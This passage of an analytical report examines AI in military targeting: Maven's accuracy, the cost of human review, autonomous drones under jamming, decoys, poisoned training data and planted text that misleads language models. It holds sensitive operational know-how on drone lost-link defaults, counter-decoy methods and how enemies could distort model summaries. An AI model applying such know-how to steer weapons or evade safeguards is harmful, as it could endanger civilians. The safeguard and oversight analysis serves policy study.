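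Both sets of figures are out of date. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployment in Somalia and that special operators disconnected it, but the system has changed a great deal since then. Newer public figures are hard to find, and Military Times was still citing the 2024 figures in March 2026.

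Recent civilian software still performs worse in unfamiliar places. Milestone Systems' *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026) describes a contest in which teams trained software on traffic video from an American city. Accuracy fell by 43 percent in a European city that was not in the training data, and by 55 percent for small objects such as distant pedestrians. This is a reason to test Maven separately in each new theatre, although it doesn't measure how good Maven is today.

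Testers can correct the scores by checking them against cases where they know the truth. To be reasonably sure that detections with a score of 0.95 are right at least 95 percent of the time, they would have to check about 60 at random and find no mistakes. If they found one mistake, they would need to check more than 90 in total. They would have to repeat this for each kind of sensor, terrain and target, and they can't rely on past strikes, because a crater often doesn't show what stood there before. Where nobody has done this testing, the screen should display "untested here" instead of a number. Khachatryan would have systems fall back to surveillance when conditions are uncertain.

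### The radar file from start to finish

Put together, the measures give the radar on the hill a path like this:

| Step | Software | People | What stops the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the file | Finds the site in pictures, dates each fact, merges copies | Analysts add what they know from elsewhere | A key fact is too old |
| 2. First judgement | Hides its label, then shows it with a calibrated score | An analyst records what the site is and whether she would strike it | She and the software disagree |
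| 3. Independent check | Requests a new picture, searches public maps and the no-strike list | A colleague studies the results without seeing the file | The new evidence conflicts with the label, or there is none |
| 4. Threshold | Combines the evidence into one probability | Leaders have set the threshold beforehand | The probability is too low |
| 5. Second review, for high-risk targets | Picks out files that meet the criteria | A senior analyst judges the case afresh | The senior analyst disagrees |
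| 6. Decision | Estimates the damage nearby | A lawyer advises, and the commander weighs the harm and gives written reasons | The commander refuses, or an objection has no answer |
| 7. Before launch | Watches for new pictures and objections | The mission commander confirms or aborts | Something important has changed |

Suppose the software's calibrated score is 0.95, so the odds are 19 to 1 that this is an air-defence radar and not a weather radar. A colleague studies a new photograph. Analysts using such photographs correctly recognise 90 percent of air-defence radars but mistake 10 percent of weather radars for them. If he concludes it is an air-defence radar, the odds rise ninefold to 171 to 1, and the probability to about 0.994. If he concludes it is a weather radar, the odds fall to about 2 to 1, and the probability to 0.68, well below the threshold. If he merely rereads the old database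 entry, the odds stay at 19 to 1, no matter how many colleagues do the same.

Software can handle nearly all of the collecting, dating, comparing and calculating. People should make the first judgement, set the threshold, answer objections and weigh the expected harm. Software may stop a file by itself, but only a named person should be able to restart it. A mistaken stop usually causes some delay when the target is a fixed radar, whereas a mistaken release can't be undone.

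### Testing and training

Testers should try to make the system fail before an enemy does. Khachatryan wants every tool to undergo hostile testing before it enters service, and a new legal review whenever the software or its data change. For the radar program, the tests should include decoys, weather radars, snow and camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets at the front because the rest are under camouflage.

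Tests should include the reviewer as well as the software, because a reviewer can reduce the software's errors or add to them. Testers should give real analysts realistic target files with known mistakes, at the pace they would face in war, and count how many mistakes they catch and how many sound targets they reject.

Experience helps people resist bad advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. An officer whose first week with a system goes perfectly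 is in much the same position as these radiologists after ten mammograms, so her training should include convincing system failures from the first day.

She should also know how the system performed in its tests. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser when they believed it had been thoroughly tested, which is sensible only if it had been. An officer who is told that a program is "extensively tested" should be able to find out whether it was tested on hills like this one.

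### When checking becomes clicking

Any measure meant to make people stop and think can become a routine they complete without thinking. Kraus cites Katrina Manson's book on Maven, in which an officer who used the system described agreeing with its detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. At that volume, an officer who must type a reason for each approval will soon start pasting in the same sentence.

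*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. Officers in a hurry will look for ways around such designs.

Interrupting people less often and at better moments may help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a ten-second pause that appeared only when a user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved the final decisions. A targeting system can't easily ask an officer to rate her trust, but it could slow her down after a long run of quick approvals or when the target is near a school.

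Commanders can also measure whether the checks still work. Some airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check. A targeting staff could likewise plant files with known errors, as long as the system removes them before anyone assigns a weapon. If an officer catches 18 of 20 planted errors in the first week and 8 of 20 in the fourth, her approvals have become less reliable, even if the log shows that she completed every step. She may need rest or retraining. If the whole shift shows the same decline, the list is too long for the staff, and the commander has to shorten it or find more reviewers.

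## How much speed does human review cost?

US Army leaders preparing for a large war in Europe expect more targets than their staff could review. In Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026), Brigadier General Steven Carpenter says the Army must be able to develop, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, while also defeating 600 to 1,200 missiles and long-range drones. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler calls such a target list "beyond the human scope" and says no headquarters could hold enough people to process all the data.

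### The case for speed

Missile defence allows the least time for human review. At 1,200 a day, a missile or drone arrives every 72 seconds on average, and a competent enemy would send them in waves. If a missile flies one kilometre per second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away, the crew has 30 seconds before it arrives.

Moving targets allow a little more time, but a truck-mounted launcher can still fire and drive off before a slow headquarters approves an attack. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that his staff had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

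Speed also has a cumulative effect. Klare reports that US officials valued Maven's pace in Iran because it let the US disable Iranian forces faster than they could recover. Carpenter hopes that the ability to strike on such a scale would deter attacks on NATO.

If one side waits for a person's approval and its rival doesn't, the rival may act first every time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, accepts that a military gains an advantage if it can observe, decide and act faster than its adversary. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) has heard testimony that China is rapidly closing the gap in AI. A cautious planner won't assume that an enemy will wait for human approval, though outsiders can only guess how serious this danger is because armed forces rarely reveal how much they delegate to machines.

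### What the exercises measured

The most impressive staffing figure comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison is about efficiency, and firing at practice targets shows little about how often the smaller team would hit the wrong building in a war.

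Much of the time saved probably comes from clerical work. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, estimates in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. On an eight-hour shift, 3 percent is about 14 minutes. If software did all the collecting, the same analyst could spend half an hour thinking about each of 16 targets. But Army leaders want to use the time saved to make more decisions, and Probasco describes their goal as 1,000 good ones an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, twenty people who did nothing else would have a little over a minute for each decision.

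The Air Force has timed one part of the work, drawing up plans, in experiments called DASH. In the second, in summer 2025, teams matched weapons to targets. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, for example because they used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the software was about as accurate as people. It also reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute on each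 solution would need about five hours to review those for a single problem.

The software did better in the third experiment, that autumn. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read it. Drafting options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the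 tools was ready for operational use. The 97 and 48 percent figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance.

Even if these results are accurate, they leave time for human review. If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, a person can check it for ten minutes and still finish eight minutes sooner.

Figures from the Iran war are less precise. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours, but also that targeting timelines had gone from days to seconds. He may mean different steps, and neither figure shows how long anyone spent checking a target. Software has not taken over that checking. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "earned its place" but that automated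 intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). On his account, software may recognise a building quickly, but a person still has to work out what the building is for.

### What a thousand reviews cost

The number of reviewers a force needs is

analysts = targets × minutes per review ÷ minutes per shift.

Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, or about 63 analysts each working one eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, the time that officers described for low-ranking names in Gaza, one person could finish in under six hours. The longer review therefore takes about 62 more people. If the corps added 63 reviewers to its team of 20, the team would still be about 4 percent of the size of the 2003 cell.

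The delay is also shorter than 500 hours, because 63 analysts working at the same time can finish the reviews in one shift. Hiring more analysts shortens the queue, but each review still takes half an hour. Review is therefore mainly a staffing problem when the target is a factory, but extra analysts can't make it fast enough for a launcher that will leave in ten minutes.

The half hour is an assumption. If a careful review took four hours, 1,000 targets would need 500 analysts, which few headquarters could find. Getting a fresh photograph may also take longer than studying it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how AI could help with ammunition supply and air planning, and found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which was in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

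Armed forces can do much of the review of fixed sites before a war. Four analysts could review 1,000 sites in a month of ordinary working days. Once the fighting starts, someone compares each site's file with a new picture, which might take two minutes. Only sites that have changed get another full review. The table shows the work left for the day of the strikes.

| Method for 1,000 targets | Hours of work that day | Analysts |
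|---|---|---|
| A 20-second look at each | 6 | 1 |
| A 30-minute review of each | 500 | 63 |
| Two independent 30-minute reviews of each | 1,000 | 125 |
| Reviewed before the war, 5% have changed | 58 | 8 |
| Reviewed before the war, 20% have changed | 133 | 17 |
| Reviewed before the war, software compares the pictures, 5% have changed | 25 | 4 |

The method can miss changes that happened before the first picture, as Minab illustrates. The school had been there for about ten years, so comparing pictures from January and February 2026 would have shown no change. The review before the war therefore has to establish from independent evidence what each site is, and later comparisons have to go back to the date of that review. Such evidence existed for Minab, where surveillance by December 2025 had shown dozens of people in the school's courtyard, according to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality,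 Not Tepid Legality'*.

According to the same article, thousands of sites needed updating before the war. At half an hour per site, 63 analysts could have reviewed 5,000 sites in one working week. This estimate doesn't support the claim that checking was impossible, though the analysts would have needed up-to-date pictures and the right expertise.

### Sorting decisions by the time available

When a missile is seconds away, there is no time for human review, so people have to exercise control in advance. They can limit a defensive gun to targets moving at certain speeds and in certain directions within a set area, and switch it on only when they expect an attack. The limits need to be narrow. In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that met its broad criteria for an enemy missile.

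Some air defence is less urgent. A drone detected 20 kilometres away and flying at 50 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes to arrive. A person can approve that shot, though perhaps not a hundred at once. Cost is another reason to set rules beforehand. Stanley calls it "a losing equation" to fire a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone, and an automatic system with no rule about which interceptor to use could lose money this way very quickly.

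With moving targets, there are only minutes to act, and fast software can leave more of that time for human judgement. Suppose a launcher will stay put for ten minutes and a missile takes four to reach it. If finding the launcher and planning the strike take three minutes, a person has three left to review the strike. When that work took two hours, the launcher had gone before anyone could review anything. Three minutes is enough to ask whether the picture shows a launcher, who is nearby and whether anything has changed. Commanders would have to settle the permitted area, the type of target and the acceptable harm beforehand. If the reviewer still can't tell whether the target is a launcher or a lorry, a drone can follow the vehicle until she can.

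Some decisions have a slow part and a fast part. Analysts can spend days establishing whether a man belongs to an armed group, and only his location and the people around him need checking at the last moment. A force that runs both checks under the shorter deadline wastes time it could have spent on the first.

For planned strikes on fixed sites, a force has time for a person to give informed approval to every target. CSET notes that the US military still plans its daily air missions on a 72-hour cycle, and CSET thinks AI could shorten it. A half-hour review takes less than 1 percent of that cycle and would take about 2 percent of a 24-hour one.

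When time is short for such targets, the attacker is often the cause. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026) that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack on Iran left less time to finalise targets.

The military argument for striking everything on the first day is that surprise works only once, and surviving launchers and air defences will shoot back. But this argument is much weaker for factories. Klare cites a White House count of 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. A commander with too few reviewers could strike launchers and radars first and leave factories and minor naval buildings until someone has reviewed them.

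### Is faster better?

The White House count works out at about 340 targets a day, which 22 analysts could review at half an hour per target. Manson told GZERO Media that Maven can process about 5,000 a day, nearly 15 times as many. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because staff dismiss some of the targets that Maven processes. Still, they suggest that over the campaign as a whole, aircraft, missiles and decisions about what was worth hitting limited US strikes more than software did, and that finding targets faster would mostly have added to the number waiting to be struck.

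Mistakes also use up weapons that the United States or its allies could use later. If 5 percent of the 13,000 targets had been wrong, the force would have used at least 650 bombs and missiles on them. The Ukrainian article *Провал розвідки і технологій* (Focus.ua) mentions that the United States has warned allies of delays in missile deliveries while it refills its own stocks, and calls this dangerous for Ukraine.

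A wrong strike can also help the enemy by leaving the real target standing and giving the enemy a grievance to publicise. The Los Angeles Times reports that in September 2026 UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike and another US attack the same day were war crimes. Such a finding makes it harder for governments that provide the United States with bases or intelligence to justify that help to their own courts and voters. It is difficult to measure how much allied support the United States has lost because of Minab.

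Marijan warns that faster targeting can also spread mistakes faster. Mistakes therefore need to be corrected quickly, but the US military was slow to do so. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about Minab, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command had tightened its targeting procedures by September.

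Escalation is a separate risk, because even a strike that hits its intended target can cause it. Suppose a patrol drone loses its way and crosses a border, and the neighbour's air defences shoot it down. Software proposes a strike on the battery that fired, an officer approves it within three minutes, and the neighbour strikes back just as quickly. The two states could be exchanging missiles before either government learns that the drone had strayed by accident. According to GZERO Media, the US military knows that AI is prone to escalation and does not yet have a sufficient fix.

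Fast air defence can also give leaders more time to decide. If they trust it, they can absorb a first attack and find out what happened before responding. Without that trust, they may feel they have to strike first. So it makes sense to delegate missile interception to machines and leave strikes on another country's territory to people with the authority to wait. Those people should also decide whether to fire on aircraft that may have anyone on board, as the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 showed.

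The best reply to all this is that slowness costs lives as well. A launcher that survives for another half hour may fire at a city. Counting only deaths, review does more good than harm if

errors caught × deaths per wrong strike > attacks during the delay × deaths per attack.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 suspected launchers, 50 of them misidentified, and catches 40 of the mistakes. If each wrong strike would have killed three civilians, she saves 120 people. If 50 real launchers each fire one missile during the delay, and each missile kills two people, 100 people die because of the delay. At three deaths per missile, 150 die, which is more than the review saves. Some people would still prefer the review, because they hold a force more responsible for the people it kills than for those it fails to protect.

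Taking half an hour to review a strike on a factory adds almost no danger, since hardly any factory will cause a death in that time. Defenders of speed are right about launchers that are about to fire, but most of their argument doesn't apply to a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

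## What happens when links are jammed and data are false?

A person who has three minutes to approve a drone strike on a launcher also needs a working radio link to receive the drone's video and send her command. If the enemy jams the link with radio noise, she can neither see the target nor approve the attack. So if a person must approve every attack just before impact, anyone with a strong enough jammer can stop the attack.

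Jamming is routine in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. A drone therefore tends to lose contact as it nears its target. Even without enemy jamming, hills and buildings block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, told Business Insider that a steep dive can interrupt the satellite connection of the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone.

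Some drones on both sides trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable keeps a person in control until impact, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. The other solution is to let software fly the last stretch alone.

### From lock-on to impact

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (2026) describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone crew seemed to have moved into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots had already tried with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both down. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a small drone that guides itself automatically in the final part of its flight.

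1. The operator picks the target. Lipa's navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed that this was the right warehouse.
2. The drone locks on. Lipa flipped a switch, and the software took over the steering.
3. The link drops. As the Bumblebee neared the ground, it lost all contact with the two men.
4. The drone continues. Its software kept the warehouse in view and corrected the course and speed until the drone hit an outside wall and exploded. It isn't clear whether the blast hurt anyone.

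Lipa and his navigator chose the building, so the Bumblebee was not acting as an autonomous weapon here. They decided a little earlier than they would have with an ordinary drone, and could not reverse the decision once the link dropped. The gap between decision and impact is usually short. According to CSIS, such software recognises targets in combat from about one kilometre away on average, a distance that a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers in about 33 seconds.

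The software can still influence what the drone hits. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and if he marks a spot away from a car, it adjusts to the car. Although this is useful when he is aiming at the car, it is dangerous when he is aiming at something beside it.

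Automatic guidance appears to make drones much more likely to hit their targets. In 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported a Ukrainian official's estimate that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. The official expected AI to raise the hit rate to about 80 percent. CSIS later estimated the rate at 10 to 20 percent without automatic guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. The average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate, so it falls from about eight at 12 percent to 1.3 at 75 percent. This fits CSIS's finding that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

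These figures come from officials, soldiers and manufacturers, not from controlled trials, and they overstate the gain for the best pilots. CSIS says that highly skilled operators already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so guidance would roughly double their rate. A success means only that the drone reached what the pilot marked. If the pilot marked the wrong vehicle, better guidance makes it more likely that the people in it will die. On the other hand, a drone that completes its attack doesn't crash onto whatever is below.

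Ukraine has adopted the technology quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its spread to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for mid-range ones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz) includes greater autonomy against jamming among the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains.

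### Drones that choose their own targets

Most of these drones still attack a target that a person has picked. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that the systems in the field largely keep a human in the loop, and Ukraine's stated policy is that a person must make any decision to strike. But there have been exceptions, the first known one in 2024.

That year Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that the drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. According to *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian account from June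 2026, Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final phase, and Kokhanovskyy wants them changed.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, has since said that the country tested another fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, against fuel stores and military equipment. It isn't clear how those tests fit with the rule. Fedorov sees autonomous systems that attack targets as the next stage of the war, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*.

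Russia is moving in the same direction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russia has used the V2U, a drone that can select its own targets, in combat since February 2025. On 6 July 2026 a smaller type, the Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

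Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was flying the drone. It had a camera but no antenna, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. It carried a small Nvidia computer with pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. People had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the software was meant to pick the final target there, such as a propane tank.

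This evidence comes from one side in the war, although the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. It also doesn't show that the software killed these three people by choosing the wrong target. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A pilot might have avoided the wall. But people sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, which endangered civilians there no matter who or what picked the final target.

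Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* (2026) reports that some experts argue such drones can be more precise than ones that fly to fixed coordinates, while critics reply that they may fail to tell civilians from combatants. Both may be right, because software that finds the propane tank is less likely to hit the flats next door but may be unable to recognise the family filling up their car beside the tank.

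All the Ukrainian manufacturers who spoke to Military Times said they leave the final decision to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk said the operator always orders the strike, so as to spare civilians. He complained that camouflage hides more than half the targets from automatic targeting, but he thinks automatic targeting works for large offensives, when the targets are in the open.

Other reports are more favourable to the software. CSIS says it can pick out decoys and camouflaged equipment that people would miss. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda quoted a speaker who was delighted that AI can see a target from a kilometre away when a person may not see it at all. This doesn't necessarily contradict Matviyuk, since software may spot a half-hidden lorry sooner than a tired pilot and still miss most of what the enemy has hidden well. The software's performance also changes as each side adapts, which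 is why developers keep retraining it.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely remove humans from targeting decisions.

### Authority given in advance

Someone has to approve an attack before launch, and limit what that approval covers, if nobody will be able to approve it later. Suppose a commander sends several drones to find truck-mounted launchers in a valley and expects to lose contact with them. Four limits on the approval matter most. UN negotiators have also discussed limits on area and duration.

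- Area: The drones may attack only inside the valley, which analysts have already searched for houses. An expert told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the right area before the software starts searching.
- Duration: The approval expires after 20 minutes, because the analysts' knowledge of the valley is soon out of date.
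- Target type: The drones may attack launchers, not "vehicles". One Ukrainian guidance kit in CSIS's study recognises tanks and artillery but also infantry, civilian cars and minivans, so someone has to decide which of these labels permit an attack.
- Number of attacks: If the software mistakes tractors for launchers, a limit of three attacks means that it can destroy at most three tractors. Drones that have lost contact with each other can't keep a common count, so the commander has to give each one its own allowance before take-off.

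The drones must not be able to relax these limits themselves, as the uncrewed vehicle did in Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation story.

In the test near Bakhmut, the commanders chose where to send the drones but apparently put no limit on the type of target. This is a serious defect even at the front, where there may be few civilians, because the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he had seen nothing but drones on the battlefield until he surrendered, and a drone set to destroy everything could not have spared him.

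Authorising a drone in advance to attack launchers is easier to defend than authorising it to attack people, because limits on area and duration cannot establish whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting when the drone finds him.

### Abort, wait or continue

The commander also has to decide what happens when a drone loses contact with its operator. Suppose the operator has identified a launcher on a road outside a village, and the link drops while the drone is on its way to attack it.

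| Default | What the drone does | Military risk | Civilian risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Turns back or lands in a safe place | The enemy can protect the launcher with a jammer, and the launcher may fire | Low near the launcher, but its missiles may kill people elsewhere |
| Wait | Circles outside the jammed area for up to five minutes | The launcher may drive off, or air defences may shoot the drone down | Low if the operator looks again before the attack, though the drone may crash on the village |
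| Continue | Completes the attack | Lowest, unless the launcher is a decoy or friendly troops have arrived | Nobody can stop the attack if a bus pulls up beside the launcher |

Waiting only postpones the decision, because the battery will run out. The commander therefore needs a second default for when the five minutes are over.

The danger of continuing depends largely on how long ago a person last saw the target. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each minute that civilians will come close enough for the explosion to hurt them. If the link drops after the drone has locked on from a kilometre away, the drone arrives about half a minute later, and the chance is about 0.5 percent. If the link drops 20 kilometres from the target, the drone needs 11 minutes, and the chance is almost 11 percent. A commander could reasonably choose "continue" for the first case, especially if the launcher is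 about to fire, and "wait, then abort" for the second.

A drone can also have one default for flying and another for attacking. CSIS describes a widely used Ukrainian guidance system with a "cruise control" mode, which the pilot switches on when jamming begins. The mode keeps the drone flying without a link, at the same height, speed and direction, but doesn't choose anything to attack. The pilot looks for a target once the drone has passed through the jamming.

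Ukraine went further in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. Ukraine says that drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. Military aircraft parked on an air base suit this default unusually well because they are easy to recognise and few civilians are near them. The same default would be much harder to defend on the road outside the village.

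The enemy will respond to whichever default a force chooses. If drones always abort when they lose their link, the enemy will buy more jammers. If they always continue, jamming them at the end of the flight is pointless, and the enemy will put more effort into decoys. A force therefore has good reason to keep its exact settings secret, but it can still disclose who chooses them and who reviews the results.

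### False positions and decoys

Software can detect that it has lost contact and start the chosen default. False data are more dangerous in one respect, because nothing seems wrong. In spoofing, for example, an enemy transmits false navigation signals so a drone calculates the wrong position. The limit on area then offers no protection, because the drone may be over the next village while its software places it in the valley.

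A drone can also use other sources to find its position. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry on drones that compare roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite pictures. This method can also fail, because snow can cover a road and an old picture may not show a new one. But snow and false signals are unlikely to produce the same wrong position, so a cautious design would compare the position from the pictures with the one from the signals and treat a large disagreement like a lost link.

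Decoys are an older form of deception. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery, and CSIS reports that these confuse people as well as software. The usual result is a wasted weapon, which can be expensive. In *The human firewall*, a 2026 consultancy paper, Baines points out that cheap drones and decoys can make a defender use up far more expensive interceptors.

A second kind of sensor can expose some decoys. One US reconnaissance drone in CSIS's study carries a thermal camera that can help show whether a vehicle was recently running. Suppose that 40 of 100 apparent launchers are decoys, and that 32 of these fool the software that examines ordinary images. If only 30 percent of decoys fool the thermal camera, and its errors are unrelated to the software's, about 10 decoys pass both tests. But if the enemy designs the decoys to fool both, all 32 may pass. The thermal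 camera will also lead to some real launchers being rejected because their engines are cold.

Deception can also protect civilians. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defences now include plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition in Russian drones.

### Corrupted training data and planted text

An enemy can also interfere with software long before a mission. If misleading pictures get into the data used to train a program, it may overlook or mislabel one type of vehicle. Ukrainian companies are exposed to this because they often train small programs on small sets of pictures, some from social media. This lets them respond quickly to new camouflage. But Russians can post misleading pictures on social media, and a few of these do more harm in a small set than in a large one.

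Engineers can reduce the risk by recording where each picture came from and who labelled it. If a source proves unreliable, they can remove its pictures and retrain the program. They can also keep a separate set of trusted pictures for testing. CSIS reports that Ukrainian authorities let approved companies train software on selected military data in a secure environment, which should be safer than collecting pictures from the internet.

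Frequent retraining is hard to combine with Khachatryan's demand for a new legal review whenever software or data change. If each review takes weeks, a force will be using software trained on camouflage that is weeks out of date. One compromise would be to approve routine updates that pass a fixed set of tests, and to require a full review when an update adds a new type of target or the software will be used in a new region.

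Sabotage is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. The overconfident US Air Force program of 2021 had apparently learned from unsuitable data, and an outdated record was enough to cause the error at Minab. Investigators who find a wrong label therefore can't assume an enemy planted it. Good records of where the data came from help in either case.

Language models are vulnerable in a different way, because they can't reliably separate information from instructions in the reports, messages and web pages they read. An enemy could therefore write a text that distorts the summary an officer receives or, if the model can use other software, affects what the model does with it. Baines warns more generally that AI may find a pattern in false material without recognising that someone planted it, and may blend weak and strong sources into one smooth answer.

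The first precaution is to prevent a model that reads outside material from changing a target list, a no-strike list or the limits on a drone. Its summaries should link each claim to the original document, and someone should read that document before a strike relies on the claim. This takes time, and it works only if people open the links. But skipping these precautions is worse, because an enemy could trick a force into bombing a clinic and then publicise a real atrocity.

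### When a person is as easy to deceive

Human scepticism is most useful when the person has information that the software lacks. Suppose a program labels an object in a valley as a launcher. An analyst who has watched the valley all week might notice that the object has never moved, although launcher crews usually change position to survive. She suspects a decoy and asks for another source. The program might also have flagged a possible decoy if its designers had given it the whole week's pictures instead of only today's.

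A drone pilot often works from the same picture as the software, sometimes in poor resolution and, according to CSIS, with a delay of two or three seconds. Pavlov and Hunder write that Mex, from 20 kilometres away, attacked what "appeared to be a Russian tank". If it was a good decoy, his approval would have added little protection, however conscientious he was. In such a case, an independent check from another sensor or angle is worth more than a second person watching the same video.

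Allies can also mislead each other. Baines points out that agencies and coalition partners who rely on similar software and data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement looks like confirmation. Two countries could each report a launcher to the officer on the basis of the same planted photograph.

Too much suspicion also helps the enemy. If staff doubt every report of a launcher, real launchers will have more time to fire, and the enemy won't need many decoys. Hitting a decoy in an empty field wastes only a cheap drone, so it may not be worth waiting for a second source. If there are houses nearby, the object could be a farm vehicle with a family beside it, and the staff should wait.

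Nobody can act on new doubts once the link drops, so a commander's reports of false navigation signals or decoys in the valley are a reason to change the drones' default there from "continue" to "abort" before they take off.

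## What do national rules require of commanders and weapons?

A commander can decide whether drones that lose their link should abort or continue, but national rules determine whether her country may build drones that find their own targets. The main US rule on this is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026.

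### What Directive 3000.09 requires

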